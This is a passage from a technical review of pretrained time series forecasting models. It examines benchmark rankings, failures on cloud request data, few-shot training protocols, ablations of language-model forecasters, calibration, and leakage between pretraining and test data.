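| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 42.6% | 30.0% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 79.6% | 42.2% | 30.2% |
| Toto 1.0 | 72.4% | 40.8% | 28.2% |
| Moirai 2.0 | 67.4% | 39.3% | 27.2% |
| TFT, trained | 51.4% | 32.2% | 20.5% |
| Statistical ensemble | 45.5% | 20.7% | 16.4% |
| CatBoost, trained | 34.4% | 23.0% | 23.7% |
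| Seasonal naive | 19.6% | 0% | 0% |

Because the scores are geometric means, the rows can be compared directly. Chronos-2's quantile loss is 0.527 times the rule's, and that of TFT, the best of the trained models, is 0.678 times the rule's, so Chronos-2's loss is about 22% lower than TFT's. On MASE, Chronos-2's lead over CatBoost is about 15%. Shchur and colleagues resampled the tasks to check whether the gaps depended on which tasks were selected. Chronos-2 kept its lead, but the order of TiRex and TimesFM 2.5 could easily reverse.

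Part of Chronos-2's lead comes from using covariates, which TiRex and TimesFM 2.5 did not use in this test. On the 42 tasks whose covariates change over time, Chronos-2's skill was 47.0% with covariates and 40.9% without them.

The live leaderboard has newer entries than the paper's table. *TabPFN-3.5* reports that in September 2026 TimesFM-3 led 29 methods on fev-bench, ahead of two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto 2.0. The TabPFN-3.5 model came sixth without any fine-tuning on time series. It treats forecasting as ordinary regression on calendar and seasonal features, so a good zero-shot score does not require a model built for time series. Timestral has since taken the lead, and Chronos-3 is newer still.

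Organisations that build these benchmarks often rank their own models on them. Salesforce created both GIFT-Eval and Moirai, and Amazon created both fev-bench and Chronos. Two of TIME's authors work for Datadog, which they disclose. There is little sign of bias in fev-bench, since its ranking stays nearly the same when every industry gets equal weight, and rival companies' models have led it. But the choice of tasks still affects the result. Chronos-2's lead, for instance, would have been smaller on a benchmark without covariates.

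### Hyndman's criteria

The statistician Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, accepts that pretrained models change how organisations produce forecasts but sees no proof yet that they make forecasts more accurate in general. He recommends three checks:

- Are the statistical baselines well built, with proper tuning and the same advantages, such as combining several methods?
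- How does the model perform on the user's own data, with forecasts from several dates?
- Is the gain in accuracy worth the total cost, including computing, delay, dependence on a supplier and forecasts that are hard to explain?

He adds that leaderboards rarely report how models respond to structural breaks, irregular data or missing values.

fev-bench does fairly well on the first check, since it includes a combination of classical methods. That combination crashed on four tasks, where it received the seasonal naive rule's score, but four tasks in 100 cannot explain a gap of more than 26 percentage points in skill.

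The evidence on computing time is less favourable to classical methods than Hyndman suggests when he calls them cheap and fast. The median time per 100 series on fev-bench was 0.8 seconds for Chronos-2 and 147 seconds for the statistical ensemble. However, these times depend on hardware, and pretrained models usually need a graphics processor to run that fast. A single classical method also takes less computation than an ensemble.

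### The failure on cloud data

Toner and colleagues tested six pretrained models on requests to Huawei's cloud functions, which are small programs that run on demand. They built four datasets, D1 to D4, from four regions. Each dataset has 7 to 18 series that record the total number of requests in every five-minute interval over 30 days. The series have strong daily cycles and large spikes. All models received the last 520 values as input.

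The two baselines were the seasonal naive rule with a season of one day and a linear model refitted every 200 steps to all the data so far. The table gives the MASE for forecasts of 96 steps, or eight hours. TTM is a small pretrained network, and VisionTS is a pretrained image model that forecasts by completing a picture.

| Dataset | Seasonal naive | Linear | VisionTS | TTM | Moirai | Chronos | TimesFM |
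|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 1.88 | 1.99 | 1.97 | 2.28 | 2.66 | 5.62 | 5.75 |
| D2 | 1.40 | 1.55 | 1.71 | 2.40 | 3.64 | 4.34 | 5.06 |
| D3 | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.43 | 1.94 | 2.68 | 2.81 | 3.47 |
| D4 | 1.30 | 1.58 | 1.42 | 2.37 | 2.61 | 2.85 | 2.67 |

The seasonal naive rule beat every pretrained model on all four datasets at all three horizons tested. The linear model also beat every pretrained model in all 12 comparisons, except that it lost to VisionTS in 5 of them. VisionTS did well largely because its forecasts closely matched the rule's, with a median correlation of 0.9992 on D1.

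Some forecasts were also erratic. In one example, Moirai's forecasts were sensible at two time steps but chaotic and inaccurate at the step between them, although consecutive context windows share all but one of their values. This behaviour could cause an automatic system to add or remove servers for no reason, and an average error would not reveal it.

The design puts the pretrained models at a disadvantage, though. A day has 288 five-minute values, so the window of 520 covers less than two days. A pretrained model must infer the daily cycle from a single repetition, whereas the seasonal naive rule is given the season's length and the linear model can learn from weeks of data. The window similarly left out the most useful comparison for the San Diego Saturdays. Toner and colleagues also excluded highly random series, which probably favoured a rule that repeats yesterday, although they fixed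 this selection before testing any model.

The models date from 2024 and include the smallest version of Chronos and a small Moirai. In GIFT-Eval's results from the same year, pretrained models also did much worse than PatchTST on web and cloud data, so the weakness was not unique to Huawei. To find out whether the weakness remains, someone would have to repeat the test with current models and a window of at least a week.

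### One household, one river and some simple curves

Karaouli and colleagues also tested pretrained models on two years of daily electricity use in a single home. They trained SAMFormer, a transformer with fewer than 50,000 parameters, on this record and fine-tuned a 500-million-parameter version of TimesFM. With 128 days of context and a 128-day horizon, SAMFormer had an MAE of 4.28 and TimesFM had 4.49. They conclude that a small dedicated model can outperform a large pretrained one.

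Karaouli and colleagues' own zero-shot results weaken this conclusion. With the same context and horizon, TiRex had an MAE of 3.78 without training on the household, lower than either trained model. They do not state whether the zero-shot and trained results cover the same test days. The two-year record is also very short for this purpose, since it holds only two non-overlapping windows of 256 days. Without a naive baseline, it is unclear whether an MAE of 4 is good for this home.

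Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, took the opposite approach and made the tasks almost trivial. Their SimpleTimeBench generates series from 28 processes, including straight lines, exponential growth, sine waves and random walks. One version adds a covariate that contains the target's future values, shifted back in time, so a model could forecast perfectly by copying it. They tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto and found three weaknesses:

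- On trends and cycles, forecasts leaned towards the historical mean. A measure of this tendency, with an ideal value of 0.5, was 0.69 for Chronos-2, 0.66 for Toto and 0.80 for Moirai.
- Forecasts of exponential growth were too flat.
- The models hardly used the covariate. On random walks, it lowered Chronos-2's MAE only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of repeating the last value.

Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on exponential series reduced three error measures on such series by more than half. Rescaling each window therefore doesn't prevent the model from learning this kind of growth.

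The covariate problem also appeared in real data. Two gauges on the Delaware River are 100 miles apart, and changes upstream reach the lower gauge about 14 hours later. Ghoroghchian and colleagues compared Chronos-2 with a DLinear of only 840 parameters trained on the river. In a second test, they gave both models NVIDIA's future share price as a covariate. The table gives the MASE:

| Test | DLinear alone | DLinear with covariate | Chronos-2 alone | Chronos-2 with covariate |
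|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware River | 8.82 | 6.69 | 7.16 | 6.74 |
| NVIDIA share price | 11.29 | 4.29 | 10.56 | 9.90 |

Without the upstream gauge, Chronos-2 forecast the river better than DLinear, and with the gauge it did almost as well. It lacked the 14-hour delay specific to this river, which DLinear had learned in training. Zero-shot tests are designed to exclude this kind of knowledge. The share-price test is artificial, since no trader has tomorrow's price, but it shows how little Chronos-2 used even a perfect clue.

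This finding does not necessarily conflict with fev-bench, where covariates raised Chronos-2's skill by six points. Many covariates in fev-bench, such as holidays and promotions, are known in advance for the forecast period, whereas in SimpleTimeBench the model has to detect that a past stretch of one series predicts the future of another.

### Can users trust the stated uncertainty?

A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that 10% of outcomes fall below its 10% quantile, 20% below its 20% quantile and so on. The probabilistic calibration error (PCE) averages the mismatch over the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9:

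$$\text{PCE}=\frac19\sum_{q}\big|\,\text{share of outcomes below the forecast } q\text{-quantile}-q\,\big|.$$

A PCE of 0.05 means the shares are off by 5 percentage points on average. Leaderboard scores such as CRPS mix calibration with accuracy, so they don't measure calibration separately.

Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, measured the PCE of five pretrained models: Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM 2.0, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong. They compared them with N-BEATS and ARIMA, which they fitted to each dataset, on forecasts of 64 steps:

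| Dataset | Five pretrained models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 0.012–0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 |
| Shop sales, daily | 0.031–0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
| Blood glucose, 5 minutes | 0.031–0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 |
| Heart rate, 1 second | 0.048–0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 |
| New York crime, daily | 0.014–0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| US patents, monthly | 0.154–0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 |
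| Artificial pure noise | 0.004–0.012 | 0.072 | 0.122 |

Except on patents, the pretrained models were well calibrated, with no general tendency to be too confident or too cautious. On patents, every method was overconfident. The pretrained models also became overconfident when they had to forecast 256 steps ahead by feeding their own forecasts back in as input.

The comparison with ARIMA is doubtful. For pure noise from a normal distribution, the correct intervals are easy to compute, and a working ARIMA should get them almost exactly right. But its intervals covered outcomes 24 percentage points more often than stated, averaged over the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% levels. Intervals twice the correct width would give 25 points. A likely explanation is a fault in how the study produced ARIMA's intervals, which is the kind of problem Hyndman's first check is meant to catch. The pretrained models'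 errors are low regardless of this baseline, but their advantage over classical methods depends on it.

A broader study, *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), tested 14 models on GIFT-Eval's 55 short-horizon tasks and showed that calibration errors at different forecast steps can cancel when averaged. If 5% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile at the first step and 15% at the last, the average is 10%, which looks like perfect calibration. Measuring each step separately raised the PCE by 40% on average, and Chronos-2's rose from 0.064 to 0.092. Errors also depended on what the model forecast. When Chronos-T5 predicted congestion in Seattle, 29% of actual speeds exceeded its 90% quantile instead of 10%. This fits the earlier finding that intervals are least reliable when traffic is changing between free flow and congestion.

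Calibration can be improved by a simple correction that replaces each quantile with one that would have had the right coverage on earlier forecasts. On daily Seattle traffic data, Chronos-2's 90% intervals contained only 77% of outcomes before the correction and 91% after it was fitted to the earliest forecasts. But such a correction has to be learned from the past. Across all models, it lowered the PCE, pooled over all steps, by 37% when fitted to the earliest fifth of the forecasts and by 67% when fitted to forecasts from random dates. The difference suggests that calibration itself drifts. Adler and colleagues had left the effect of distribution shift on calibration to future work.

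## What does training on a small fraction of the data test?

A new road sensor, product or site has a short record. As Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Foundation Time Series Model*, most industrial series, such as demand and sales, are short. The M3 forecasting competition, for instance, included 645 yearly series of 14 to 40 values. The owner of such a series can use a zero-shot model or train a forecaster on that short history. Few-shot tests are supposed to show how well the training option works.

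Most few-shot tests simulate a short record by training on only the oldest part of a long one, so they measure the combined effect of scarce and outdated data.

### The 5% and 10% protocols

These tests spread with forecasters built on language models. Zhou and colleagues introduced one of the first, GPT4TS, in 2023. It feeds patches of a time series into GPT-2, a language model trained on text, and leaves most of GPT-2's parameters fixed. The hope was that a model already trained to process sequences of words would need few examples to learn to process sequences of numbers.

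Jin, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the same test in *Time-LLM*, training on the first 10% or 5% of the training part. Their forecaster leaves all of Llama-7B, a much larger language model, unchanged and trains only the layers around it, which have fewer than 6.6 million parameters. It expresses each patch as a mixture of word representations and adds a text prompt that describes the dataset and the task and gives a few statistics of the window.

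Researchers still use both percentages, as in *One-for-All* (Dey, Dev and Schoen-Phelan, 2026) and *CLAIR* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026). Both papers adapt GPT-2 to forecasting.

The exact rule matters on small datasets. Five per cent of ETTh1's 8,640 training hours is 432 hours, the figure that Kuvshinova and colleagues give. That is less than the 512-hour context window that Jin and colleagues use, so it would not yield a single training pair. Kim, Shin and colleagues therefore take one full context window plus the first 5% or 10% of what remains. With T values in the training part, a context of L, a horizon of H and a share p, the number of training pairs per variable is

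$$N=\lfloor p\,(T-L)\rfloor-H+1.$$

For ETTh1 at 5%, the share of the remainder is 0.05 × (8,640 − 512), or 406 hours. Together with the first window, that makes 918 hours. The same calculation for other datasets gives:

| Dataset, 5% | Time steps used | Days covered | Pairs, H = 96 | Pairs, H = 336 | Pairs, H = 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 918 | 38 | 311 | 71 | none |
| Traffic | 1,100 | 46 | 493 | 253 | none |
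| Electricity | 1,407 | 59 | 800 | 560 | 176 |
| ETTm1 | 2,214 | 23 | 1,607 | 1,367 | 983 |
| Weather | 2,330 | 16 | 1,723 | 1,483 | 1,099 |

The ETTh1 training subset has 918 hours. Only 406 remain after the first input window, too few for a 720-hour target, so papers leave that cell of their tables empty. The shortest horizon yields 311 training pairs, but each spans 608 hours, so they all overlap and provide less information than 311 separate pairs would.

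### Old data as well as scarce data

The 918 hours end on day 39 of the record and the test part starts on day 481, so the newest training value is about 442 days old when testing begins. With the full training part, it is 120 days old. A real sensor with 38 days of history has just as little data, but its newest reading is an hour old.

The few-shot training data also come from a different season than the test data. The test part covers roughly days 116 to 235 of the second year. The full training data include that part of the year once, but the first 38 days do not include it at all. On Weather, models in the 5% setting train on the first half of January and are tested on mid-October to December. When error rises from the full-shot to the few-shot setting, some of the increase may therefore come from drift or an unfamiliar season rather than from the smaller number of examples.

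The few-shot protocol makes the task easier than real use because it keeps the full validation set. *LLM4TS* (2023), a paper on another early forecaster of this kind, reports using the same validation and test parts in few-shot and full-shot runs. On ETTh1, that leaves 2,880 hours of validation data, three times as many as the 5% model trains on. If researchers use this data to decide when to stop training, the model benefits from recent information that the owner of a new sensor would not have.

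### Averages that leave out the hardest horizon

Papers usually report the average error over horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. If the 720-step result is missing for training on 5% of the data, the average covers only the three shorter horizons, which are usually easier. Cutting the data from 10% to 5% can then appear to improve the forecasts.

On ETTh2, CLAIR's average MSE is 0.385 with 10% of the training data and 0.373 with 5%, but the 5% average covers only three of the horizons included in the 10% average. Over those three horizons, the 10% average is 0.366, so the additional data did help. ETTh1, which has the same length, has the same mismatch, and there it understates how much the error grows when the data are halved. The published averages rise by 20% (from 0.559 to 0.672), but over the three shared horizons the rise is 36% (from 0.495 to 0.672).

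Jin and colleagues' results on Traffic show the same pattern, with an MSE of 0.429 at 10% of the training data and 0.423 at 5%. By the calculation above, Traffic also has no 720-step result at 5%.

The empty cell doesn't explain every case in which less data gave a lower error. When Kim, Shin and colleagues ran PatchTST on ETTh2, its MSE was lower with 5% of the training data than with 10% at each of the three horizons that have results for both. The cause could be random variation between training runs, or it could be drift, if the 17 extra days resemble the test period less than the first 38 do.

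### Keeping the newest data instead

Kuvshinova and colleagues changed the protocol by keeping the most recent part of the training data, next to the validation part, and by setting its length in seasonal cycles instead of percentages. The same percentage can describe very different tasks, because five per cent is 432 values for ETTh1 but only 34 for ILI, a weekly record of influenza-like illness.

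Their results for ETTh1 can be set beside those of Kim, Shin and colleagues, who kept the oldest data. The table gives the MSE for forecasts of 96 hours:

| Training data | Source | GPT4TS | DLinear | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 918 hours | Kim, Shin and colleagues | 0.622 | 0.557 | 0.646 |
| First 1,324 hours | Kim, Shin and colleagues | 0.458 | 0.451 | 0.563 |
| Last 768 hours | Kuvshinova and colleagues | 0.410 | 0.451 | 0.467 |
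| Last 1,536 hours | Kuvshinova and colleagues | 0.406 | 0.422 | 0.387 |
| Last 3,072 hours | Kuvshinova and colleagues | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| All 8,640 hours | Kim, Shin and colleagues | 0.383 | 0.368 | 0.383 |

Training on the last 768 hours gave errors 19–34% lower than training on the first 918 hours, despite using less data. Neither period comes from the same part of the year as the test data, so both lack examples from the test season. The age of the data is a plausible reason for the difference, but the two teams also used different context lengths and settings. Neither team ran a direct test, which would train the same model on the first 918 hours and the last 918 hours of the training data. The difference between those two errors would measure the effect of age, and the gap between the error from the last 918 hours and the full-shot error would mostly measure the effect of scarcity.

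Kuvshinova and colleagues also show how a model performs after training on very little data. With a context and a horizon of 96 hours each, 192 hours of data contain exactly one training window. After training on that window, iTransformer had an MSE of 0.905, not much better than the MSE of about 1 expected from always forecasting the mean. The MSE fell to 0.609 with 384 hours of data and to 0.470 with 768 hours.

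### Did the language model help?

In an early test using 10% of the training data, Jin and colleagues reported that their model's average MSE was 5% lower than GPT4TS's, more than 8% lower than PatchTST's and more than 12% lower than DLinear's. They attributed the lower error to knowledge activated in the language model.

Those margins are small compared with the disagreement between papers. *Towards a General Time Series Forecasting Model with Unified Representation* (2024) presents ROSE, a forecaster pretrained on time series, and includes its own table of 10% results. The next table compares the average MSE on ETTh1 in three papers, all labelled "10%":

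| Forecaster | Time-LLM paper, 2023 | ROSE paper, 2024 | CLAIR paper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT4TS | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.591 |
| Time-LLM | 0.556 | – | 0.688 |
| PatchTST | 0.633 | 0.470 | 0.726 |
| DLinear | 0.691 | 1.355 | 0.531 |

DLinear is either the worst or the best of these forecasters, depending on the paper. With so few training pairs, the learning rate, the stopping rule and the context length probably matter more than they do in full-shot training. Time-LLM's result changed at least partly because Kim, Shin and colleagues gave every language-model forecaster the first six layers of GPT-2. Jin and colleagues had themselves found that replacing Llama with this smaller model raised the 96-hour error from 0.448 to 0.571.

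None of this shows whether the language model contributes anything, because a forecaster such as GPT4TS also has patches, window rescaling and trained input and output layers. Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested the contribution directly in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* They made three versions each of GPT4TS, Time-LLM and CALF, another forecaster based on GPT-2, by removing the language model, replacing it with a single attention layer, or replacing it with a single transformer block. They kept the other parts the same and trained every version on the full training data of 13 datasets.

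With two error measures per dataset, there were 26 comparisons for each forecaster. At least one of the simpler versions beat Time-LLM in all 26, CALF in 22 and GPT4TS in 19. The table gives some of the MSE values for Time-LLM:

| Dataset | With Llama | Llama removed | One attention layer | One transformer block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.417 | 0.405 | 0.422 | 0.429 |
| Electricity | 0.164 | 0.171 | 0.167 | 0.161 |
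| Traffic | 0.421 | 0.428 | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| New York taxi rides | 0.163 | 0.176 | 0.157 | 0.141 |

The count of 26 out of 26 somewhat favors the simpler versions, since it uses whichever of the three did best in each comparison. In the published figures, removing Llama lowered the error in 16 comparisons and raised it in 9, with one tie. The single transformer block did better than Llama in 19 and worse in 5, with two ties. So the main conclusion doesn't depend on picking the best of three. The simpler versions also cut training and inference time by up to three orders of magnitude.

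Tan and colleagues also started the language models from random parameters, which discards everything learned from text, and found no effect on accuracy. The language models did not help in a few-shot test with 10% of the training data either. The few-shot result contradicts the original argument for such forecasters most directly, because knowledge from text was supposed to matter most when data was scarce.

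There is no strong reply so far. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), the evidence on language models in numerical forecasting is mixed, and a fair ablation must keep the encoder, normalisation and tuning effort the same. Tan and colleagues kept the surrounding parts, but their replacement layers were fully trainable while Llama's parameters stayed fixed, so the versions also differ in how much of the model could adapt to the data.

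The 2026 papers could have settled this question for their own methods. Kim, Shin and colleagues removed several components of CLAIR one at a time, but not GPT-2. In their few-shot tables, DLinear has the lowest MSE of the ten methods on ETTh1 and ETTm1 with both 5% and 10% of the training data. It does badly elsewhere. On Electricity at 5%, its MSE is 0.296, compared with CLAIR's 0.181, so a plain linear model isn't a safe default for short records.

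Tan and colleagues limit their conclusion to forecasting from numbers alone and see more promise in tasks that combine series with text. Their result is not evidence against pretraining on time series. ROSE, which is pretrained on time series, had an MSE of 0.397 on ETTh1 after training on 10% of the data. That is well below GPT4TS and slightly below the 0.408 that Jin and colleagues report for Time-LLM trained on all the data.

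### How much history do classical methods need?

Someone with a growing record has to decide when to switch from a zero-shot model to one fitted to the series. Kuvshinova and colleagues concluded in 2024 that even a few real examples were more useful than a zero-shot model, but each of their zero-shot models had trained either on synthetic series or on a single dataset from the M3 or M4 forecasting competition. Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, made a similar comparison using models pretrained on large and varied collections of series.

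They define the break-even point as the smallest number of training values at which a classical method is at least as accurate as the best zero-shot model:

$$n^*=\min\{n:\ \text{error}_{\text{classical}}(n)\le\text{error}_{\text{zero-shot}}\}.$$

The study covers 30 datasets and six training fractions: 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%. Each fraction is the most recent part of the training data. The pretrained models are two sizes of Chronos-Bolt, three sizes of Moirai, and the much smaller Lag-Llama. The classical methods are the seasonal naive rule, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and XGBoost. Each combination of dataset and random seed required 24 classical runs, 6 zero-shot runs and 60 runs with fine-tuned models, for a total of 8,100 runs across the 30 datasets and three seeds.

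The zero-shot models were ahead at every fraction on 16 datasets. Classical methods overtook them with at most 5% of the training data on 6 datasets, and with 20% or more on the other 8. The table gives examples, with the MASE of the best method of each kind when the classical methods had all the training data:

| Series | Training values | Zero-shot | Classical | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
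| Pedestrian counts, hourly | 13,355 | 0.381 | 1.291 (XGBoost) | none |
| ETTh1 oil temperature, hourly | 10,452 | 0.293 | 0.403 (exponential smoothing) | none |
| Influenza-like illness, weekly | 579 | 1.767 | 2.760 (exponential smoothing) | none |
| US births, daily | 4,383 | 1.645 | 1.652 (ARIMA) | none |
| Solar power, 10 minutes | 31,536 | 1.339 | 1.133 (seasonal naive) | 630 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 4,552 | 1.742 | 1.615 (seasonal naive) | 91 |
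| Hospital data, monthly | 50 | 1.218 | 0.831 (exponential smoothing) | 25 |
| M3 competition, monthly | 49 | 2.061 | 0.602 (ARIMA) | 24 |
| Ride-sharing, hourly | 197 | 0.326 | 0.288 (ARIMA) | 197 |

Zero-shot models did best on seasonal series whose values soon stop depending on the recent level, such as pedestrian counts and electricity demand. Classical methods did not catch up on those series even with more than 10,000 training values. The six series on which they caught up early are mostly smooth and change little from one step to the next, so a simple extrapolation is hard to beat. Jerome and Simon had instead expected classical methods to catch up early on noisy series, because pretraining would help little there.

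### Does accumulated history really reverse the result?

The study's details give less support than its summary to the idea that classical methods start behind and catch up as data accumulate. On 10 of the 14 datasets with a break-even point, a classical method was already ahead at the smallest fraction of the training data on which the study could fit one. On the monthly M3 series, for example, the break-even point counts as late because its 24 values are half the training data, but ARIMA had not lost at any smaller fraction, because the study could not fit it there.

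On the remaining four datasets, classical methods trailed the zero-shot model at first and overtook it when given more data. The zero-shot model was ahead again on two of them, daily M4 series and sunspots, once all the data was used. On a third, monthly M4 series, classical methods finished about 1.5% ahead. Ride-sharing is the only clear case in which more history gave classical methods a lasting lead.

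The design also limits how much additional data could help. Exponential smoothing and ARIMA use at most the latest 200 training values. On 13 of the 30 datasets, 2% of the training data exceeds that limit, so these two methods use the same data at all six fractions. The seasonal naive rule has nothing to fit, so only XGBoost could learn from a longer record on those 13 datasets.

At forecast time, every method receives the whole history before the test window, up to 2,048 values for Chronos-Bolt. The fractions restrict only the data that the classical methods train on. The test suits a company that has long records and wants to know whether fitting a model is worth the effort. It does not imitate a new sensor, because a sensor with 50 readings would give a zero-shot model only 50 readings too. Jerome and Simon acknowledge this and leave the restricted-context test to future work.

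Their main practical rule covers series with fewer than 700 training values and at least slight seasonality. They measure seasonality as

$$S=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{remainder})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{series}-\text{trend})},$$

where the remainder is what is left after removing trend and seasonal pattern, and the rule requires S to be at least 0.05. For such series they recommend a zero-shot model while less than 20% of the history is available, followed by new comparisons as the record grows. Ten of the 30 datasets meet the condition. On four of them, classical methods lost at the small fractions. On the other six, the zero-shot model won by default, because the study required at least 15 training values or one full season, whichever was longer.

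This default win is partly artificial, because the study left out the seasonal naive rule at some fractions. The rule has nothing to fit, so it would give the same forecasts at every fraction. On monthly tourism data, its MASE is 1.108, which is lower and therefore better than the best zero-shot model's 1.364. Anyone applying the recommendation should therefore run the rule as well. With all the data, the zero-shot model was still best on six of the ten datasets.

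Jerome and Simon recommend a pilot that compares a zero-shot model with classical methods trained on 5–10% of the data. They tried to predict the winner from series length, seasonality, noise and autocorrelation, and were right for 40% of the datasets. Always picking the zero-shot model would have been right for 53%.

Fine-tuning the pretrained models on the small fractions did not reliably improve on zero-shot forecasting. Jerome and Simon mainly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Even with all the training data, its error was more than 5% below the best zero-shot error on only 3 datasets and more than 5% above it on 11. On weekly M4 series, the MASE rose from 0.509 to 0.772. Training all parameters was even less stable. With at most 5% of the hospital data, the largest Moirai reached a MASE of 20 to 26, compared with 1.22 for the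 best zero-shot model. All datasets shared one recipe of 50 to 300 training steps, with no validation data to decide when to stop, so a more careful procedure might avoid some of these increases in error.

The counts of 16, 6 and 8 are uncertain. Each "dataset" is a single series, either one variable or an average over up to 200 series, and the score comes from at most five forecast windows. The zero-shot lead on US births is 0.4%, and changing a few test dates could reverse it. An average over many series is also smoother than the individual series, so the result for hospital data may not hold for a single hospital. Jerome and Simon chose public datasets that earlier benchmarks had used, so the zero-shot wins are evidence of transfer only if the pretrained models had not trained on the same series.

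## Has a pretrained forecaster already seen the test data?

Some zero-shot tests may use data that a pretrained model has already trained on. ETTh1, a dataset on which zero-shot models beat every classical method in Jerome and Simon's study, may be an example. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) lists it in the pretraining data of Lag-Llama, one of the six models in Jerome and Simon's study. Another of the six may have made the winning forecasts, so this doesn't prove that earlier training on ETTh1 explains the result.

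In the AR(1) series with a noise variance of 4, no forecaster can have a one-step MSE below 4 on average without knowing the future. Suppose a model has trained on the test period, and its forecast is a weighted average of the best possible forecast (80%) and the memorised true value (20%). Its errors are 80% of the noise, so its MSE is 0.8² × 4 = 2.56. It hasn't trained on the following year's values, so its MSE on those rises to 4. The noise variance of real data is unknown, so a low error alone doesn't show that a model has memorised the test values.

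### The same archives for training and testing

Developers of pretrained forecasters and builders of benchmarks take series from the same public archives. Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 models and identified 401 datasets. Only 6% of these had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any model. Australian Electricity Demand, for example, was pretraining data for Lag-Llama and a zero-shot test for Chronos and TimesFM.

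Overlaps are hard to find because archives rename and transform their data. The Elecdemand dataset is a subset of Australian Electricity Demand with its values divided by 1,000. The division doesn't prevent leakage if a model rescales each context window, because the rescaled values are the same in both versions. The Chronos pretraining data include solar power from all US states at 5-minute and hourly intervals, while GIFT-Eval tests models on Alabama's solar power at intervals from 10 minutes to a week. Different datasets can also be mistaken for duplicates. Two archives each have a 2015 ride-sharing dataset that cites the same source, but one contains Uber trips and the other Lyft trips.

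Benchmark builders have missed such overlaps. Meyer and colleagues found that three of the test datasets in FoundTS had been used to pretrain TimesFM, TTM or UniTS. They put the advantage of models pretrained on these datasets at 47–184%, compared with 0.3–14% for the best pretrained model on the other datasets. An error can't be more than 100% lower than another, so the percentages are presumably relative to the smaller error. The comparison mixes different models and datasets, so it doesn't isolate the effect of leakage.

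Leaderboards do not always exclude models whose pretraining data overlap with the benchmark. When Liu and colleagues compared Moirai 2.0 with other models on GIFT-Eval, they left out fine-tuned models and those without public code, but kept the original Chronos and TimesFM, which have partial overlap.

### Direct and indirect leakage

Leakage is direct when the training data includes the test series itself, and indirect when it includes a correlated series from the same period. For example, a model trained on the German DAX index through 2020 has information about the American S&P 500 in the same months, because the pandemic affected both. Withholding the S&P 500 from training doesn't prevent this.

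If a related series has correlation ρ with the target, a linear forecast that uses the related series' values for the same dates can remove at most a share ρ² of the target's variance. The limit is 81% for a correlation of 0.9 and 40% for 0.63. To benefit, a pretrained model would also have to have retained the related series and apply it to the right dates.

Meyer and colleagues tested indirect leakage on the stock market crash of early 2020. They trained two versions of a small transformer from scratch on 484 series, including seven stock indices but not the S&P 500, which both versions then had to forecast. In one version, the index data ended in December 2019. In the other, they continued to December 2020 and so overlapped the test period. Up to 1 May 2020, the MAE was 216.9 index points without the overlap and 190.2 with it. The overlap lowered the error in eight of ten runs with different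 random seeds, by 11.6% on average. After 1 May, the two versions were almost equally accurate, with MAEs of 108.3 and 108.7.

The ten published results imply a 95% interval of about 4 to 50 points for the difference before 1 May, so the size of the effect is uncertain even for this one crash. Part of the gain may also be legitimate, because pretraining should teach a model what crashes look like in general. The version with the overlap had trained on a crash, while the other version's index data, from 2015 to 2019, contained none of that size. A third version, trained on the crash of 2008 but not on 2020, would help to separate general knowledge of crashes from leakage.

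The effect can be larger when almost all the training series resemble the target. In a 2024 experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz, described by Meyer and colleagues, a model trained on other public transport in Madrid forecast ridership on the city's metro. Its MAE fell from 439 to 248, or by 43%, when the training series also covered the test period.

Indirect leakage is a particular problem for tests of drift, because large shocks affect many series at once. Part of TimesFM 2.5's training data runs to November 2023. If the model forecasts electricity demand in the spring of 2020 well, this may be because it trained on other series from that spring, which would not help it forecast the next shock.

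### Moirai with and without the benchmark's data

The data used to pretrain the 2024 version of Moirai shared nine combinations of dataset and sampling interval with GIFT-Eval. Aksu and colleagues retrained the model on a collection without them and compared the two versions. The table gives the percentage error relative to the seasonal naive rule, first for the original model with leakage and then for the retrained one. All three datasets record traffic:

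| Dataset and horizon | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, 5 minutes, short | 0.84, 0.87 | 0.67, 0.84 | 0.66, 0.83 |
| Seattle, 5 minutes, medium | 0.75, 0.77 | 0.42, 0.83 | 0.33, 0.85 |
| Seattle, 5 minutes, long | 0.70, 0.75 | 0.50, 0.78 | 0.46, 0.81 |
| M_DENSE, hourly, long | 0.71, 0.91 | 0.53, 0.61 | 0.49, 1.69 |
| SZ_TAXI, 15 minutes, medium | 0.65, 0.60 | 0.71, 0.64 | 0.71, 0.60 |

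The original model was more accurate in 17 of 27 comparisons at short horizons, 6 of 9 at medium horizons and 9 of 9 at long horizons. These counts exclude the hourly Seattle data at medium and long horizons, because the published figures are the same as those for M_DENSE. On the 5-minute Seattle data, the larger models gained far more from leakage than the small one, as one would expect if larger models memorise more.

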